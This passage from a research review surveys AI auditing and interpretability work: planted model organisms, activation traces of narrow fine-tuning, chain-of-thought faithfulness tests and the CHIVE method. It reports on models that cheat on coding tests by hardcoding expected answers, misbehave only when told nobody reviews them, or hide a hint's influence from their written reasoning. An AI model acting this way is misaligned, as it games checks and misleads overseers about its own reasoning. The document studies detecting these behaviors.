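Other tools drew the agent away from better methods. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort investigating them. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly one-third as often as agents without them.

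The agent also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the visible tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behavior, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows the answer can recognize such a clue, so the second test without the agent is easier than an audit. The same problem appeared in Pando, where GPT-5.1 sometimes left out fields that a tool had ranked highly.

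The tools did help in some cases. With one document-trained model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using chat alone, eight using the sparse autoencoder and 14 using the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 using either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion, so the white-box tools weren't necessary even here.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

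Planting a behavior can also leave evidence that a naturally acquired behavior would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of random web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right]$$

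Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x_n$, taken from a middle layer, and $N$ is 10,000. The texts are unrelated to the planted behavior, so differences specific to one text should mostly cancel in the average. The constant shift that remains reveals the subject of the fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues decoded the shift into tokens, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to that subject. They also added the shift to a model's activations while it generated text. One model, trained on risky financial advice, responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by promoting high-growth stocks.

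They gave these activation results to an agent and tested it on 33 model organisms. With five questions to each model, the agent identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of them. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39 percent of them, even with 50 questions to each. The agent with the activation results recovered the details less often, earning at least four of five points for only 30 percent of the models.

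Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its training error by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the corresponding part from the original model. The error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary web text, it fell in two of the three, as expected if the models had overfit.

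Fine-tuning a model for general chat left little or no trace of this kind. A tool can therefore score well on narrowly trained models by detecting a signal that broader training may not leave. Similarly, a method can find the tall spikes in some time-series benchmarks without examining the classifier.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and the agents no longer reached an average grade above two when the amounts were equal. Mixing also weakened the planted false beliefs, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so a tool might fail on a model trained this way partly because there is less to find.

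### The model organism lottery

Szablewski and colleagues separated these two effects by training models in different ways until the models showed the same behavior about equally often. They planted three harmless behaviors: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian dishes when suggesting food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military subjects. The models were OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about one billion parameters.

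Four of the seven training techniques use transcripts or documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Two more use direct preference optimization (DPO), with and without unrelated data. DPO trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, and it reduced the damage to Pando's models. For the seventh technique, Szablewski and colleagues rebuilt the DPO stage of OLMo's original training and worked the behavior into its data, instead of adding it to a finished model. This integrated version imitates how a model might acquire a fault during ordinary development. Repeats with reshuffled data and models trained on a different source of examples bring the total to 61.

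They measured the strength of each behavior on 435 prompts about the relevant subject. In the main comparison, OLMo's submarine models mentioned submarines in 75 to 81 percent of their answers, and its cake models showed the false beliefs in 23 to 31 percent. With few exceptions, each model's rate was within six percentage points of the rate for the integrated version with the same planted behavior. Differences of that size are relatively large for Italian food, where OLMo's rates ranged from 9.2 to 14.5 percent and the untrained model already reached 3 percent. On unrelated prompts, the behaviors almost never appeared.

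Szablewski and colleagues tested four white-box tools:

- An activation oracle described differences between the trained and original models on unrelated prompts, and a language model guessed the behavior from the descriptions.
- Activation steering added the average difference to the model's activations, and a language model guessed the behavior from the resulting text.
- The logit lens converted the average difference into tokens, and the score was the share of probability on relevant ones.
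- The Jacobian lens did the same with a correction for the way a model's representations change between layers.

Before applying the model's output matrix $W$ to an activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, the Jacobian lens multiplies the activation by $\bar J_\ell$, the average derivative of the final layer's activation with respect to $h_\ell$. Leaving out normalization, the two scores are

$$\text{logit lens}=Wh_\ell,\qquad \text{Jacobian lens}=W\bar J_\ell h_\ell$$

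At the last layer, they are the same.

The table shows the logit lens scores for the OLMo models at that layer.

| Training technique | False cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.4% |
| DPO with unrelated data | under 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| DPO alone | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 16.2% |
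| Transcripts alone | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents with unrelated data | 2.1% | under 0.1% | excluded |
| Documents alone | 2.4% | under 0.1% | excluded |

The excluded submarine models showed the behavior in ordinary answers to unrelated prompts, so finding it didn't require a white-box tool. Among the others, the score varied by a factor of 20, although they all mentioned submarines about equally often. The ranking also changed with the behavior. Transcripts alone gave by far the clearest signal for submarines but almost none for cakes, for which documents gave the clearest signal.

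The other tools' results also varied widely, and their rankings of the training techniques often changed with the behavior. The integrated version was usually among the hardest for the oracle and for steering. Switching from OLMo to Gemma also changed some rankings. Only the cake models were retrained with reshuffled data, which made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the spread in their results. Using synthetic submarine examples in place of the original ones generally made the behavior harder to find, even with the same training technique and a similar rate of mentions.

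In eight comparisons on OLMo, adding unrelated data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable effect. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behavior constant, while in the earlier experiment the planted beliefs weakened along with the traces.

They also trained 96 more models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. The teachers were the trained models and some models that only had the behavior described in their prompts. Each student had a different architecture from its teacher, because a student can pick up hidden traits from a teacher built on the same model. The oracle identified the behavior in 41.1 percent of judgments on the trained models, 16.3 percent on their students, and 5.6 percent on students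 of DPO teachers.

A distilled model learns the behavior from a teacher model's normal writing, without seeing the unusual texts that trained the teacher. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that this may be why distilled models are harder to read, and they recommend including them in benchmarks as a difficult test that takes few resources to make. The harder test isn't necessarily more realistic, though, because nobody has established how readable natural behaviors are.

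All the main results rely on comparing a model with its version from before the behavior was planted. The oracle and the logit lens generally did worse without this comparison, and an outside auditor may not have the earlier version. Sparse autoencoders produced so little signal on unrelated prompts that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results; only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the noise, at 0.062 against 0.057. The models were small and the behaviors harmless, which limits how far these numbers apply to the latest models, but a tool's score on one model organism is clearly a poor predictor of its score on another with the same behavior.

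### Checking what the training planted

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues recommend checking the planted behavior and also whether the model keeps its general knowledge and chat ability, and whether its writing and activations on unrelated prompts resemble the original model's. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by planting biases in medical answers, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. The basic check tests how often the model gives the biased answer when the patient is a woman, and how often it does so when the question doesn't say the patient is a woman. The second test is needed because a model that diagnoses everyone with arthritis would pass the first.

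Their first recommendation is to use DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, since it preserved more medical accuracy for all three biases they planted. They also advise moving the trained weights $W_{\text{trained}}$ part of the way back toward the original weights $W_0$:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_0+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one model with an age bias, keeping 80 percent of the weight change ($q=0.8$) left the bias about as strong as before, but keeping 60 percent or less made it too weak. As the weights moved back toward the original model's, medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 percent of the original model's accuracy.

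The third recommendation, which conflicts with the advice of Minder and colleagues, is not to mix in chat data without a specific reason. In all six comparisons, chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's. One dataset, for example, raised the share of reasoning in bulleted lists from 1.5 to 11.1 percent. The medical models trained without chat data had almost no readable traces in their activations, so there was almost nothing for mixing to remove, but some cake models trained on documents had strong traces. Experimenters can measure the traces in their own models before deciding whether to mix.

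More natural models can be easier or harder to audit. The number of relevant tokens in the Jacobian lens rose with medical accuracy among models with a race bias (a correlation of 0.49), but fell with chat quality among models with a gender bias (−0.40).

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their KTO models had unintentionally learned to continue past the end of an answer and write the user's next message. In the worst case, this happened in 66 percent of answers. An auditor could easily have mistaken it for the planted behavior, much as a classifier can learn from an accidental difference in its training data. The models learned it because about 11 percent of the KTO training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

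A more basic question is whether the model has the stated behavior at all. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3 14B, which is smaller than the Llama in the main benchmark. They decided in advance that a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and that its rate had to exceed the original Qwen's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

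Only seven of the 13 passed. The failures included the models meant to flatter users, defer to their mistakes, promote themselves and favor Russia's interests. A model could fail because the training didn't instill the behavior or because the original Qwen already behaved similarly, so an auditor who doesn't report the behavior may not have made a mistake. The Llama versions may still pass, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that every one showed its behavior more strongly than the original Llama. But exceeding the original by any amount is a much weaker requirement than the one Kane and colleagues set.

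The screening closely parallels the checks that Bastings and colleagues made on classifiers with planted words.

| Question | Classifier with a planted word | Language model with a planted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Does the planted cause have its effect? | Nearly 100% accuracy on texts with the word | The behavior appears on more than half of the trigger prompts |
| Is the effect due to the planting? | A model trained without the word is at chance | The original model shows the behavior much less often |
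| Is the effect specific? | Accuracy falls to chance when the word is removed | The behavior is rare when the trigger is absent |

The classifier tests have clearer thresholds because the experimenter can calculate the best accuracy possible without the planted feature. Flattery has no such ceiling, and a language model usually has to judge whether an answer counts. Even with a perfect result in all three rows, a tool that reports "false beliefs about cakes" may have detected the beliefs, or only that the fine-tuning data were about cakes. A useful control would be a model trained on the same number of documents with correct facts about cakes. If the tool gives the same report for both models, it hasn't found the false beliefs.

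Kane and colleagues used controls of this kind for five models they trained themselves. Each model misbehaves, for instance by leaving out an obvious safety warning, only when its instructions indicate that nobody will review the answers. Its control learned from the same prompts but always with good answers. Kane and colleagues could not distinguish the models from their controls using ten prompting attacks, including prefilling. They then fine-tuned a random 5 percent of the parameters in each model and control on blatant examples of the bad behavior. After this, for all five behaviors, the model that already had the behavior showed it more strongly than its control. An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers a behavior, but must already suspect the behavior to write the examples.

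## From planted causes to naturally occurring behavior

An auditor of a model organism can check an explanation because somebody trained the fault into the model. Ordinary models also behave strangely, but nobody has a record of why. Researchers can approximate these cases more closely by planting a cause in the prompt of an unmodified model.

### Planted hints and stated reasoning

Suppose a model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. The experimenter adds the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and the model switches to C. Its new chain of thought may mention the professor, or it may give only other reasons for C.

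Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they used difficult reasoning tasks and biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by giving worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The bias shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which are trained to produce long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while using one.

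These rates exclude questions on which the hint made no difference. If the model would have chosen C anyway, the professor didn't cause the answer, and reasoning that leaves the professor out is correct. Reasoning that credited the professor would be wrong. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) measures the effect of a hint that names answer $X$ as

$$P(\text{answer}=X\mid\text{hint})-P(\text{answer}=X\mid\text{no hint})$$

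If the model chooses C 90 percent of the time with the hint and 85 percent without it, the hint adds only 5 points, and most of the model's C answers don't depend on the professor. The accuracy checks on classifiers with planted words serve the same purpose.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. A case counted only if the model changed its answer to the wrong option that the hint favored. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The share of acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. A second classifier looked for key phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The table covers the five hints that add text to the prompt.

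| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

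The second classifier counted any matching phrase about a professor as acknowledgment. The gap in that row suggests that models often mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer. The ranking of models also depends on the classifier, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the second classifier and seventh under Sonnet 4. With Sonnet 4 as the classifier, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of hints, nearly twice the figure from 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment all contributed to the increase.

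Some of the changed answers may be due to chance rather than the hint, because Young ran each version of a question only once. The sixth hint, which only moves the favored option to first place, produced 186 changed answers. If chance produced that many changes with the "earlier answer" hint, it would account for 29 percent of the 650 cases in the first row, and explanations that didn't mention the hint would be correct in those cases. Sampling each version several times would help separate chance from the hint's influence.

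Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their own tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then drew 128 responses per question and estimated the probability of finding at least one mention among $k$ responses:

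$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that follow the hint, and $c$ is the number of those that mention it. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 at $k=16$, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

If every response had the same chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of only 13 percent would be enough to produce a score of 0.9. A person who read one response would then usually see no mention of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is stronger. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed more than 20 percent of the answers whose reasoning had omitted the hint. The written reasoning contributed to those answers even though it left out one of their causes.

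### Predicting what the model would do

Checking for a mention works only if the experimenter knows which cause to look for. A more general test is counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior on a changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets it up in two phases. A predictor $P$ sees the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and a changed input $x_{\text{cf}}$, and guesses the model's new answer, first without the explanation $e$ and then with it:

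$$\hat y^{(1)}=P(x,y,x_{\text{cf}}),\qquad \hat y^{(2)}=P(x,y,e,x_{\text{cf}})$$

The explanation is useful to the extent that the second guess is right more often than the first. In a hint test, the changed input is the question without the hint. If the stated reason for an answer is the professor's hint, a reader can predict that the answer will change when the hint is removed.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to pass this test. A second language model reads the chain of thought and predicts the answer to the changed input. If the prediction is wrong, the model being trained rewrites its reasoning, for instance to state that the hint influenced the answer, and is trained on a version that leads to the right prediction. In one setting, the changed inputs are questions with a hint removed. In the other, a language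 model writes related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals.

Training raised the score by about 35 points for hints and 2 points for the more general questions, but the two scores are calculated differently. The score for general questions is ordinary accuracy. The score for hints is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the predictor detects a hint that changed the answer, and how often it correctly recognizes that a hint didn't. On a set of logic questions, the detection rate rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The gain for hints would still be larger if both were measured by accuracy. If hints changed a third of the answers, the same improvement in detection would add about 25 points of accuracy.

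Even the 2-point gain overstates how much the reasoning improved. On two of the four datasets, a predictor that never saw the reasoning also improved, which shows that accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings and saw no transfer between them. The score for hints against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, rose only from 53 to 57, while the score for hints in favor of an option rose from 34 to 72. A model can evidently learn to report one familiar kind of cause without becoming much better at explaining itself.

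### CHIVE

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for causes that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses to each prompt, flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of them, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it. An agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects 30 new responses after each, and measures how the rate of the behavior changes. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

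In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only one response. Removing the rest of the script made no difference, so the mistake came from the parameter names rather than the surrounding code.

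Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the correct answer, rather than the agent's explanation, which may be partly wrong or miss other causes. Each investigation yields up to four claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, and they discard the claims in between. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the change is at most 13 points, so discarding those claims removes most of the doubtful cases. The false claims are hard to dismiss at sight because each was plausible enough for the agent to test.

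They also removed claims with vague mechanisms, claims that failed when another agent repeated the edit, and edits that changed several things at once. This cut the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The main results also hold on the full set.

CHIVE can also find unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, but its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

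### Three tools and no uplift

To test interpretability tools, Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim and had it estimate the probability that the claim was true. Claude made one estimate with the text alone and another with up to five calls to a tool. The tools tested were activation oracles, which answer questions about activations; sparse autoencoders, which break activations into labeled features; and the natural-language autoencoder.

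Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built this tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short text. The other, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the error

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

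This formula does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the descriptions readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries that another model wrote. The descriptions still contain many false details. For example, when given a text about Korean royal records, one named a source that the text never mentions. The researchers therefore advise users to look for themes that recur over several tokens and to confirm them by other means.

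The table shows the area under the ROC curve on the Gemma claims for Opus 4.8 and two other predictors.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings.

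The tools did influence the predictors. Opus 4.8 changed its yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16 percent of claims, usually toward "no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones.

Karvonen and colleagues then searched the autoencoder's descriptions for any explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behavior. They found one for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). Reading the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised the share to 1.2 percent. Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation alone.

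In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up goals that streamers set, and it chose the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't named, by copying the default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had judged this correctly.

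### Why the tools helped with planted behavior

Planted tests may overstate how well these tools work, because an auditor can look for the out-of-place concepts that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. For a model trained to hide a secret word, a successful strategy is to list the concepts active at the start of its answer and pick one that the prompt doesn't contain. In CHIVE, the cause is usually a phrase in the prompt, so a tool that reports the phrase gives the predictor no new information.

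The natural-language autoencoder's best auditing result fits this account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it on a version of the model from the first auditing game, which had been trained on invented documents about a study of biases in reward models. Agents using the autoencoder could find the root cause of the model's behavior without access to those documents, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study. However, the autoencoder didn't help the agents find significantly more of the model's individual biases.

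But CHIVE also requires claims about what would happen if the text were different, whereas a description of an activation covers what the model represents at one point in the text. This difference matters even when the cause is planted. In Pando, the only white-box tools that helped were gradient methods, which estimate how the output depends on each part of the input. Karvonen and colleagues tested no gradient methods. They also excluded steering and activation patching, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict.

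*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model chose the wrong answer, they removed that square to see whether it had caused the choice. A judge then had to determine whether the square was the cause, using the autoencoder's description of the activation at the last square. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar prompt, but they tested whether the descriptions revealed that the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

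Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoder by giving it activations from more layers and earlier positions and by rewarding accurate statements. Most of their scores rose, but the score for detecting the hint's influence did not. That score had also stopped improving after the first fifth of the original training. They suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done without the hint. Training may also fail to reward descriptions of that information, since a description can help rebuild an activation without being useful to an auditor.

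Given this and the Pando results, the move from planted to natural causes is unlikely to explain the whole failure. The tools do best when the answer is a concept that the prompt doesn't contain, and worst when it is a dependence between two things the reader can already see. Tests on model organisms mostly cover the first case, so success on them is weak evidence that a tool can explain why an ordinary model gave a particular response.

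Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the autoencoder mainly for generating hypotheses, a use CHIVE doesn't test. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the autoencoder was necessary. They gave older Claude models a written summary of the behavior in each of four published cases, and the models named the reported cause among their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. However, the people who wrote the summaries already knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier.

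CHIVE also leaves out causes that a clean edit to the prompt can't isolate, such as a model's unstated belief that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this belief in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They found more signs when they steered the model's activations toward that belief and tended to find fewer when they made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief changed what the model did.

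### Training a model to predict its own behavior

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations, followed by a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They used about 37,000 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. Opus 4.6 investigated Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so the larger model's improvement can't come from a stronger model's knowledge. To save money, they collected only 10 responses per edit, so the training labels are noisier than the evaluation labels.

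Both models improved substantially on new conversations, including some generated by Petri, a source not in the training data. Their areas under the ROC curve were within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. The training also helped with planted hints, although it included no hint tests. The table gives the models' accuracy, calculated from the published error rates, at judging whether removing a hint would change their answer. Guessing would give 50 percent.

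| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| | Suggested exam answer | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| | Suggested exam answer | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

The larger model's accuracy is low because it rarely answers yes, even after training. Its probabilities rank the cases better than its answers suggest. Hase and Potts found no transfer between hints and general questions. Varied natural examples may therefore be better training material than planted ones, although the two experiments trained different skills.

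The models don't seem to predict their own behavior by introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the data about Llama, and each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Another experiment with the same two models, which used only hints, did find an advantage for self-prediction. The reason for the difference is unknown.

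A yes-or-no prediction has little practical value, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and check the result. An explanation would be more useful because it could reveal a cause the reader hadn't considered. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write full explanations, the larger model became better at recognizing when a hint had caused its answer (from 59 to 68 percent), but the smaller one didn't improve. On natural behavior, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations confidently described specific edits and their effects, but the effects were often wrong.
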